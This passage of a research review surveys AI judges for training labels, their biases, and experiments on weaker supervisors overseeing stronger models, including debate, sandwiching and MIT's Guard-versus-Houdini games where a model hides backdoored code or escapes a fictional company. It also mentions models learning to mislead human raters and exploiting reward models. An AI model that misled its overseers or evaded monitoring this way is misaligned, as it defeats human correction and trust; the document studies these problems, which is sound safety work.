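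That study doesn't account for the fact that a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where each answer is either right or wrong. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved the problems well were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When only one of two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time.

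But when Qwen was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models generally did this more often, at least on mathematics and factual questions. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's in 1,000 cases where only one is right, and its own is right in 960. If it picks its own answer in 940 of those and in 34 of the other 40, about 97% of its votes for itself are correct, but it has missed 85% of its mistakes.

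The first figure is more relevant to an annotation service, where a few bad labels in a hundred do little harm. Oversight is meant to find the mistakes that remain, so the second figure matters more there. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

### Judges that favour their students

Using a different judge may not be enough if the policy learned from that judge's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the three answer-writing models judge the trained models against one another.

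Their leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. For each student, it takes

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

and then averages the results for the two students. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the average for each student is 50% and the leakage score is 20%.

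With Mistral as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so not every pair of judges has the problem. The problem also weakened when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. The average score fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from more distant series in the same family.

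Unlike the models in Panickssery's study, these judges could not reliably recognise the writing they favoured. When asked whether a response came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so their writing did differ in detectable ways. Rewriting the responses to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, while rewording them helped less. Hiding a response's author from the judge would therefore not solve the problem.

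Student models that imitated a judge's answers had an average leakage score of 23.6%, while those trained with DPO on its preference labels averaged 5.2%. This is mildly reassuring about projects that used GPT-4 both to label data and to test the finished model.

It also complicates the result from Sharma and colleagues. GPT-4 judged their final test, and the models it compared included one trained to imitate GPT-4's answers and another trained mainly on its labels. If leakage worked the same way there, the test favoured the imitation-trained model. Human evaluators could have shown how much of that model's advantage was real.

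### Errors that models have in common

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They use "AI oversight" for both evaluation and training labels, and say that scalable oversight inspired the term.

Their measure extends an older one called error consistency:

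(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simplified version of the score, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Over 1,000 questions, each model would make 100 mistakes and they would share 55, compared with 10 by chance. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's probabilities.

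They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the link between similarity and marks remained for every judge, though it was weaker for the most capable ones.

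In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models from different developers made more similar mistakes. This limits how much adding more judges can reduce errors. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement makes it look more reliable than it is.

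Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and limited to questions with fixed options. Beyond label quality, they worry that as models improve, people will find the models' mistakes harder to spot and will rely more on AI judges, which may be increasingly likely to miss those same mistakes.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A biased judge can still be useful if its error rates are known. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it passes 62% of a model's answers overall. The true share of good answers is then

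(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

A developer can estimate an AI judge's two error rates from a small set of answers that people have also labelled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the evaluation and allows them to vary between kinds of output, as they would if the judge were biased towards longer answers. According to the paper, most existing pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply rough fixes such as combining several prompts.

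*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items in a set from a judge's comparisons, and finds that a cheap judge corrected for bias was more cost-effective than a frontier model. Correcting for the judge's bias raised the share of the top five items found from 0.61 to 0.85. When the model of the judge left out this bias, choosing comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 0.50 to 0.51.

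Telling an AI judge to ignore one feature of an answer can also make it overlook differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, instructed GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash to disregard citations. Without strong instructions, a worse answer with citations won up to 50.5% of the time, and the strongest instructions reduced this to zero. But the judges also began to declare ties between answers that differed moderately in quality. They remained at least 93% accurate when the answers conflicted on correctness, so a developer who checked only those cases would miss the problem. In training, a tie doesn't teach the reward model to prefer the better answer.

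There is also a limit to how many human labels a judge can save. In the usual method, the judge marks a very large number of answers, people mark a small sample, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's average. If the judge's verdicts cost nothing, the share of human labels still needed for the same precision is

1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half of the labels.

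The limit is tight even in a simple case where a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 10% of its answers. The judge is most useful if all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 556 human labels plus the judge's verdicts can replace 1,000 human labels. If half of its mistakes are instead acceptances of wrong answers, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the developer needs about 800 human labels. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found smaller savings than their theoretical limit allows.

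The theorem concerns evaluation rather than training labels, but its condition is close to the oversight problem. A developer testing a new frontier model usually has no better model to use as the judge. In that situation, AI verdicts can reduce the need for reliable labels but cannot come close to eliminating it.

### Sending difficult comparisons to people

Some researchers reserve human labels for the items where they will help most, which is attractive because human labels are much more expensive than AI labels. Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. He reports that on broader tests, which include reasoning, the best results come when people label a set of challenging items and a model labels the rest.

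Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system to choose which comparisons people should label and which an AI should. They collected human and AI labels for the same 10,000 comparisons, trained reward models on different mixtures, and used the results to predict which mixture would work best. The chosen mixture gave better reward models than either kind of label alone. Prompts of moderate complexity, or with moderate safety concerns, gained most from human labels. Always sending people the hardest items may therefore waste some of their time.

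Liu and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Xia and others that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers people's preferences.

Lambert notes that academic studies find AI preference labels about as good as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He offers possible reasons, such as finer control over a product's behaviour, but says nobody has studied them. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human labels as a project grows.

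Google DeepMind's proposals for oversight also include routing, but they send each item to the more reliable rater, which could be the AI for difficult items. A system that always sends difficult items to people relies on people doing better at whatever the AI finds hard. This is plausible for a delicate question about safety but doubtful for a long proof or a large change to a program.

### When the human label is the mistake

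Most of this research needs some human labels to treat as correct. The Tencent team measured its judge's accuracy against human evaluators. Panickssery and colleagues define self-preference as a model rating its own text higher when people would consider the texts equal. Li, Sun and colleagues tried several remedies for leakage, and the most effective adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples. They measured its success by agreement with human choices.

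When the human labels are wrong, these methods move estimates away from the truth. Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 summaries each contain one serious error. Human raters notice the error in 45 of them, in line with the 2022 study of model-written summaries. An AI judge notices it in 80, including 40 of the 45. A researcher who treats the human labels as correct will count 40 correct detections, 5 misses and 40 false alarms. If the researcher then uses those labels to correct the judge, the estimated share of faulty summaries will fall from 80% to 45%, although the true share is 100%.

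Better raters would reduce the problem, and the theorem on label savings assumes correct labels. But correct labels are hardest to get when a model's work exceeds its supervisors' ability. Human labels also have the low bias described in Lambert's rule only if the aim is to learn what people prefer. If the aim is to learn which answers are correct, people have systematic biases too, and collecting more of their labels will not remove them.

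Chen et al. and Goel et al. used questions with known answers instead of relying on human opinion, so they could show that a judge was defending a wrong answer. Their method works only when the correct answers are already available.

The hardest errors to detect are those that people and AI judges share. Anthropic's reward model, after training on crowdworkers' choices, preferred the fluent but wrong account of the Electoral College. An AI judge that made the same mistake would appear to agree with people.

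## How textbooks and surveys describe AI feedback, and why the cost account spread

Many newcomers learn about AI feedback from a textbook or a survey rather than from Anthropic's 2022 paper. The texts compared below mostly present AI feedback as a way to save on human labels, although some academic writers place it under scalable oversight.

No study seems to have measured how common each framing is in the wider literature. That would require collecting the sentences in which later papers cite Bai and colleagues and sorting them by what they credit the paper with.

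The claim that the annotation framing dominates is safe only for particular texts, because the closest research had other aims. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from 2020 to March 2025. The companies it covers published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578, but the company papers drew about 78 citations each and the university papers 22. These figures don't explain why researchers cite the company papers more. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) scores the philosophical positions of 94 influential alignment papers, based on a close reading. The selection began with four heavily cited papers, including the 2017 paper on human preferences and Anthropic's April 2022 paper on its RLHF assistant, but not the one on constitutional AI.

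### Three introductions to the subject

Lambert's book covers AI feedback in a chapter on synthetic data, meaning training data that an AI model helps to produce. According to the chapter, only people could at first write good enough answers and judge them reliably. As models improved, synthetic data made experiments cheaper, and more people began working on RLHF. The chapter describes AI feedback as a way to "approximate the human data piece of the pipeline" and speed up research, and Constitutional AI as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

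Lambert's book describes the judge slightly differently from Anthropic's original method. In the book, the judge compares two answers from an earlier RLHF dataset and picks the one that is better in quality and closer to the principle. Anthropic's judge compared new answers and considered only harm. The book's version is closer to what Google and the UltraFeedback team did later.

Lambert discusses models that outperform people as a matter of data quality, and the book does not include supervising them among its reasons for using AI feedback. He observes that synthetic data dominates where models are more reliable than people, and that people remain essential at the frontier of what models can do and for establishing correct answers. An engineer who learns that a model is more reliable than its raters may reasonably stop paying them, but an oversight researcher would start to worry because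 the raters can no longer check the model.

The chapter comes closer to the oversight problem when it turns to distillation. The most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, as Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture based on the chapter, points out. One solution is to give the teacher extra information instead of greater ability. The software company Cursor used this method to help train its coding model, Composer 2.5:

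1. The model attempts a programming task.
2. A judge checks the attempt against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds one.
3. The same model, now able to read the hint, recalculates how likely it would be to write each word that follows.
4. Training moves the model toward those probabilities, so that it learns to avoid the bug without a hint.

A model can improve this way without a more capable teacher, though presumably only on the kinds of mistakes someone thought to list. Lambert presents this as a training technique and does not connect it with oversight.

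*Large Language Models Post-training* (2025), a survey written mainly by university researchers, begins by noting that human labels take time and money to collect and that human evaluators can be inconsistent. It presents AI feedback as a more scalable, lower-cost source of preference data. It also cites Google's finding that a policy improved even when its judge was no larger than the policy. That result bears on whether a model can improve without a more capable supervisor, but the survey treats it as evidence of "the approach's efficiency".

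The same survey ends with seven open problems. Two concern the cost of computing, which shuts smaller research groups out of the most advanced training methods. None is about supervising models more capable than people. The closest is the first of the seven, which concerns open-ended tasks such as generating scientific hypotheses, where people might also struggle to judge the results. The suggested remedies include automatic checks for logical consistency, partly because these would reduce the need for human annotation.

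The 2026 statistical survey by Liu and colleagues also begins with the cost of annotation. It describes the goal of AI feedback as approximating human evaluation much more cheaply, and cites constitutional AI as an influential example. Its four directions for future research are privacy, fairness between groups with different preferences, safety guarantees, and the auditing of finished models, none of which addresses work that people cannot judge. The omission is understandable in a survey about estimating human preferences, where people's choices are the target.

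Liu and colleagues touch on the limits of human judgement in a passage on policies that exploit flaws in their reward models. They cite a 2025 paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, as an example of responses that reward models score highly but people judge poorly. However, people misled by a response will probably judge it favourably, in which case their ratings cannot reveal the problem.

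### Texts that connect AI feedback with oversight

In their 2023 survey, Ji and colleagues put RLAIF first among the methods of scalable oversight. They place it in a family called RLxF, where the x stands for some mixture of people and AI, and call the family a "fundamental framework for scalable oversight". They argue that human evaluations are expensive and sometimes inaccurate, and that human feedback is hard to extend to systems with superhuman abilities.

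The evidence these textbooks and surveys give for RLAIF is mostly about ordinary training. They cite Anthropic's reduction in evasive answers and Google's comparison on summaries, and they name lower cost as a benefit. Their evidence about harder tasks comes from studies in which AI helped human judges instead of replacing them. In one, researchers divided summarising a book into smaller tasks that people could supervise. In another, model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they might have missed.

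Ji and colleagues argue that all these methods work by breaking a large problem into smaller ones. That describes the book experiment well but fits constitutional AI less well, because the judge compares two complete answers. At most, constitutional AI divides up the criteria by applying one principle at a time.

Two later papers mention constitutional AI more briefly in their reviews of scalable oversight. *The Oversight Game*, by two researchers at Stanford's business school, lists it alongside debate and process supervision, which gives feedback on individual steps of reasoning. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* has a similar list. Each gives constitutional AI one sentence, crediting it with letting written principles substitute, at least partly, for continuous human judgement. Both papers therefore describe AI feedback as a replacement for human work. Listing it under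 oversight does not necessarily mean that the researchers considered it as a way to supervise a stronger model.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses constitutional AI, RLAIF and scalable oversight in one section. It describes the first two as substitutes for human labels, but places scalable oversight "one level up", as the study of whether a person and a model together can supervise problems that people handle badly alone.

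The economics survey also objects, on grounds unrelated to accuracy, that replacing human labels with AI labels makes it harder to tell whose preferences a model has learned. Researchers can trace preferences learned from human labels to a particular sample of people, but those learned from AI labels come from the written principles or from whatever the judge learned in training.

Some recent writing on oversight treats AI feedback as an existing practice that needs improvement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) groups constitutional AI with RLHF as methods that rely on people to evaluate a model's outputs. This is only partly true of constitutional AI, in which a model judged harm. The guide then turns to debate and other proposals for evaluating outputs that people cannot understand. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes both RLHF and RLAIF as common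 in current training and warns that machine labels can be "brittle or exploitable". It proposes having models argue before a judge instead.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) leaves constitutional AI out of its discussion of scalable oversight. It says human supervision is difficult because AI agents may act faster than people can review their work, or may work outside the reviewer's expertise. The methods it considers are debate, the grading of reasoning steps, and recursive reward modelling, in which reward models supervise one another in a chain and people supervise the last.

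A few texts use neither framing. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on how to write and test constitutions, introduces constitutional AI as a way for a model to supervise itself according to principles that people provide.

### Price, speed and better judges

Researchers often say they use AI feedback because it is cheap, as Google's comparison, UltraFeedback and Zephyr all do. The savings were already large in 2023 and are larger by Lambert's 2026 estimate.

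| Estimate | Human label | AI label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | $0.30 | $0.006 | 50 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | $0.67 | $0.057 | about 12 |
| Lambert, 2026 | $1 to more than $10 | less than $0.01 | more than 100 |

These figures do not show a clear trend, because the tasks and the judges differ. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers compared answers to general instructions, while Google's estimate covered reading a Reddit post and two summaries. But Lambert expects the gap to keep growing, because human labour costs about the same from year to year while models get better and cheaper. At his prices, 300,000 labels, slightly fewer than UltraFeedback's comparisons, would cost at least $300,000 from people and less than $3,000 from a model.

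AI labels are also much faster to collect than human labels, an advantage Anthropic was already seeking in 2022. In his lecture, Lambert connects this speed to current arguments about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could help build better versions of themselves.

Low prices also let more people do the research. Lambert writes that they opened experiments with RLHF to "an entire population of people previously priced out". The AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback teams gave similar reasons for their projects. This explains why these groups used AI labels rather than how they described them, but a team that chose a method because it was affordable would naturally introduce it as affordable.

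Lambert adds that the judges had to become good enough. He thinks Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were too unreliable to generate or supervise training data, and that AI judges became useful with GPT-4. This would help explain the timing, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months before AlpacaFarm appeared. Tencent found that GPT-3.5 rewarded well-presented wrong answers, which supports his view.

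Other results suggest the change was less sudden. Anthropic had already trained policies on AI labels in 2022, and even Google's smallest PaLM 2 judge produced usable labels for summaries. GPT-4 may have mattered most because it was good at judging many kinds of task and anyone could pay to use it.

### Names, measurements and access to models

Other explanations for the spread of the cost account are plausible but rest on inference. One is that Anthropic introduced two terms, "constitutional AI" and "RLAIF", in the same paper, *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. Lambert reports that people were at first confused about how the two were related. He describes constitutional AI as the example that started the broader field of RLAIF.

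Bai and colleagues at Anthropic open their abstract with the hope that AI systems can help supervise other AI systems as they become more capable, then mention that their method needs no human labels identifying harmful outputs. Lee and colleagues at Google credit RLAIF to Bai and colleagues in their own abstract, but they open with the expense of human labels and describe RLAIF as training the reward model on an off-the-shelf model's preferences. Anyone who learned about RLAIF from Google's abstract would know where it came from but might not know that Anthropic had wanted it for supervising more capable systems.

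The name may have helped the idea spread without the constitution or the interest in more capable systems. "Reinforcement learning from AI feedback" specifies only where the labels come from, so a researcher can use the method without either. The post-training survey, the statistical survey, the economics survey and Ji and colleagues all go from Anthropic's method to Google's comparison within a few sentences. This fits the explanation, but nobody has traced how they came to describe AI feedback this way. Anthropic's policy memo had also emphasised cost before Google did, in April 2023.

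The cost account may also have spread because agreement with people is easy to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic had released large sets of human choices, so a researcher could run a new judge on them and report how often it agreed. Testing oversight is harder because it requires questions that ordinary raters get wrong and a reliable way to establish the right answers. Lambert notes that much of the early research after ChatGPT tested models narrowly, as chat assistants, and that on those tests AI feedback looked most like a complete replacement for human feedback. Those were also the tests for which people's preferences were a reasonable standard.

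Comparing AI feedback with human labels is convenient, which may have encouraged researchers to think of the feedback as annotation. But they could equally have chosen this measure because they already thought of the feedback that way. Someone who wants a substitute for human labels will compare it with human labels, whatever other measures are available.

Limited access to the most capable models probably also helped the cost account spread. A university team could buy GPT-4's judgements but could not train GPT-4 or a model like it, so the model it trained was usually weaker than the one judging it.

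Lack of access to frontier models cannot be the whole explanation, because studying a weak judge requires only two models of different ability, with the weaker one supervising. Tao and Li did this in 2024. Google did not, although it had models of several sizes. Lack of access better explains why universities bought labels from strong commercial models than why so few researchers used weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

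The cost account also had the best evidence. By 2024, Google had shown that AI labels could replace human ones for summaries and chat with little or no loss, whereas Anthropic's paper had tested its judge only on policies about as capable as the judge itself. An author who knew the oversight argument well could still have written a chapter about cheaper labels, because the experiments supported that account. This seems at least as important in explaining its spread as any confusion over names.

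### Why leading labs still pay for human preferences

AI labels are cheap, so it is puzzling that leading labs still treat their human preference data as what Lambert calls a "moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. NVIDIA has documented that it trained several of its Nemotron models on a mixture of human preference labels from the data company Scale AI and feedback from language models.

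How far models have replaced people depends on the kind of data. Lambert finds that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in the data a new model learns to imitate, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still create the tests and establish the correct answers. Preference labels fall in between. Models have replaced people more completely in writing answers than in choosing between them, although RLAIF was invented for choosing.

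Human preference data may also have value beyond its labels. In his lecture, Lambert suggests that the advantage could come from the mix of prompts a company collects or from implicit feedback, which people give without being asked to rate an answer. For instance, a user who keeps rephrasing a question was probably unhappy with the earlier answers.

If Lambert is right about the prompts, experiments like Google's would miss the advantage. Google's AI judge labelled the same prompts and answers that people had already labelled, so both reward models benefited equally from the quality of that data. Such an experiment can show that AI labels are as good as human labels on a given dataset, but a company without its own users might still be unable to build an equally good dataset.

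The evidence for all this is thin. Companies publish little about their preference data, and Lambert contrasts the open research literature with the "more opaque best practices" of industry. A company might also keep paying for human labels out of caution or habit, without having tested whether it still needs them.

A company that sells a chatbot needs to know what its customers like, and asking people is a direct way to find out. The labs' spending on human labels therefore also does not show that they see those labels as a safeguard against models they cannot otherwise supervise. The harder case is work at the frontier of models' abilities, where Lambert expects people to remain essential. They can remain so only as long as some people judge that work better than the models do.

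## Experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger model

Neither Anthropic in 2022 nor Google in 2023 started with a policy more capable than its judge. Other researchers have directly studied cases where the policy is more capable. The difficulty in most of their experiments is that the judge must not know the right answers, but the researchers must know them to tell whether the supervision worked.

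### Sandwiching

People cannot yet practise supervising a model that outperforms them at nearly everything, so Bowman and colleagues used Cotra's 2021 proposal, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than an expert. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique except consulting experts or anything experts have written. Experts check the result at the end of each round.

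Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. They might ask each question in many different ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. Doctors would then grade the advice.

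The doctors don't help the participants before grading the results, because people supervising a model better than every doctor would have no expert to consult. Bowman and colleagues want methods that work on the first attempt without such correction. But only the doctors' grades can show that a method works, so sandwiching cannot test methods on tasks beyond the best experts, and applying its results to those tasks is an extrapolation.

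Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in their own experiment. Participants could chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant, but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects. The other used questions from QuALITY, a dataset about stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, though reading a story would normally take 15 to 30.

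People who consulted the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The sample was tiny, with five participants per task who answered 100 questions. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well, because the experiment requires participants who don't outscore the model. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others.

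The story task also mixes the two meanings of scalable oversight. Any fluent adult could answer its questions after reading for half an hour, so participants lacked time rather than ability. Only the exam questions tested people who lacked the necessary knowledge.

### Why people with a model's help did better

*Confirmation bias*, a study led by Gabriel Recchia of Modulo Research, reanalysed the data from this experiment. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have talked longer about the hardest questions, but the finding is still some evidence against the idea that cross-examination exposed the model's mistakes. Part of the improvement could have come from a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said.

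Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 questions right. A participant is sure of the answers to 30 of them, and the model does no better or worse on those than on the rest. If the participant answers those 30 and defers on the other 70, the number of correct answers is

30 + 0.65 × 70 = 75.5

The participant gets about ten more questions right than the model does alone, but without finding a flaw in anything the model said. If a later model gets 95 questions right, the same strategy adds only 1.5, for a score of 96.5. The advantage comes from what people know and the model doesn't, so it shrinks as models learn more.

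In its first experiment, *Confirmation bias* used questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. GPT-4 got 75% of them right. The 192 participants discussed the questions with GPT-4, knowing it was usually but not always right. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second experiment, people checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and some also had the model's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

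In the first experiment, anyone could score 75% by always agreeing with the model, so that was the score to beat. *Confirmation bias* also cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. When the AI was better, adding a person usually lowered performance.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue before a judge about which answer is right. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw will still recognise one when an opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model makes its case alone. In some early experiments, they assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. A judge who always agreed with that consultant would score only 50%, so debate had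 a much easier baseline to beat than the participants in *Confirmation bias* did.

Two studies from 2024 reached different results. Khan and colleagues, from University College London, Anthropic and elsewhere, used the QuALITY stories, which the debaters could read but the judge could not, and found that debate helped. Judges also agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weak language models as judges on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the effects were weak or absent when the judge could already see all the relevant information. Some of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages the judge had not read, which is useful but different from helping a judge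 evaluate an argument already on the page.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), by two researchers at Palaestra Research and an independent colleague, tests whether debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. A proposer model solves a problem and argues for its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. This verdict could serve as a reward label in training. In the baseline, the proposer argues without a critic but still defends the answer it chose, so the baseline is not artificially weak.

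The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract grid puzzles, which a computer can mark. Because judges tend to approve whatever they see, the researchers scored them with macro-F1, which averages two values of

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting incorrect ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100, it is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

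| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

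The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two changes are not. Where debate worked, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the false rejection rate stayed about the same. Reducing false approvals matters more for training, because a false approval rewards the policy for flawed work, while a false rejection only withholds reward from good work.

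Debate worked despite a large gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles but still judged much better with a critic's help. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by working through a counterexample. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these two conditions from general ability.

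Rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single critique provided most of the benefit at a lower cost, which makes the method more practical for a developer who needs hundreds of thousands of labels. But the study measured only label accuracy and did not train a policy on the labels. Training would reward the policy for finding arguments that fool the judge.

### Arguments that neither side can check

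A dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces so difficult that its opponent cannot find the false one, even when both know that one exists. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules that reduce it.

Under their rules, one debater (the prover) splits its argument into smaller claims, and the other (the estimator) assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the prover has written a large program with a bug that neither side can locate. The estimator can assign low probabilities to the claims that the various parts work, and it wins without finding the bug because the prover has no reliable way to show that any particular probability is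 too low.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with computing effort comparable to a dishonest prover's. In exchange, the method rejects correct arguments whose conclusion would change if the probability of one step shifted slightly. They consider this acceptable because human judgements are imprecise. Rejecting a correct argument is also safer for oversight than accepting a wrong one, though a company that wanted cheap labels would be less willing to discard good answers.

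### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdict. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) left the weak judge's labels as they were and studied what a stronger model learned from them. A small model labels the training data, with many errors, and the researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels. They then compare it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels. The usual measure is the share of the gap that the strong model recovers:

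(strong model on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 80%, the strong model recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that strong models could do better than their weak supervisors. One explanation is that the strong model already has the knowledge from its original training, and the labels only need to indicate which task to apply it to. In distillation, by contrast, the labels supply ability that the student lacks. Tao and Li's experiment with a 125-million-parameter judge also fits this explanation.

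As with other AI labels, consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones, since a capable student model may learn them well. Calculating the recovered share also requires correct labels, so this method too can be tested only where someone already knows the answers.

### Odds of success as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, all at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), systematically measured how supervision deteriorates as the policy's lead over its supervisor grows, which none of the studies above did. It used games between a Guard, which plays the supervisor, and a Houdini, which tries to escape supervision.

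They had many pairs of models play each game and gave every model an Elo rating in each role. As in Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons, the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. They then compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, which they used as a measure of general ability. They describe the relationship in three stages. Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play the game at all. Above that level, its skill rises steadily with general ability. Once it has mastered the game, as can happen in tic-tac-toe, extra ability no longer helps.

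| Game | Guard's task | Chance of success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after hearing the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the impostor among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the stronger model would win about 91% of votes on Chatbot Arena. Debate had the highest oversight success rate at that gap, 51.7%, which is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two sides. Success rates fall further as the gap grows.

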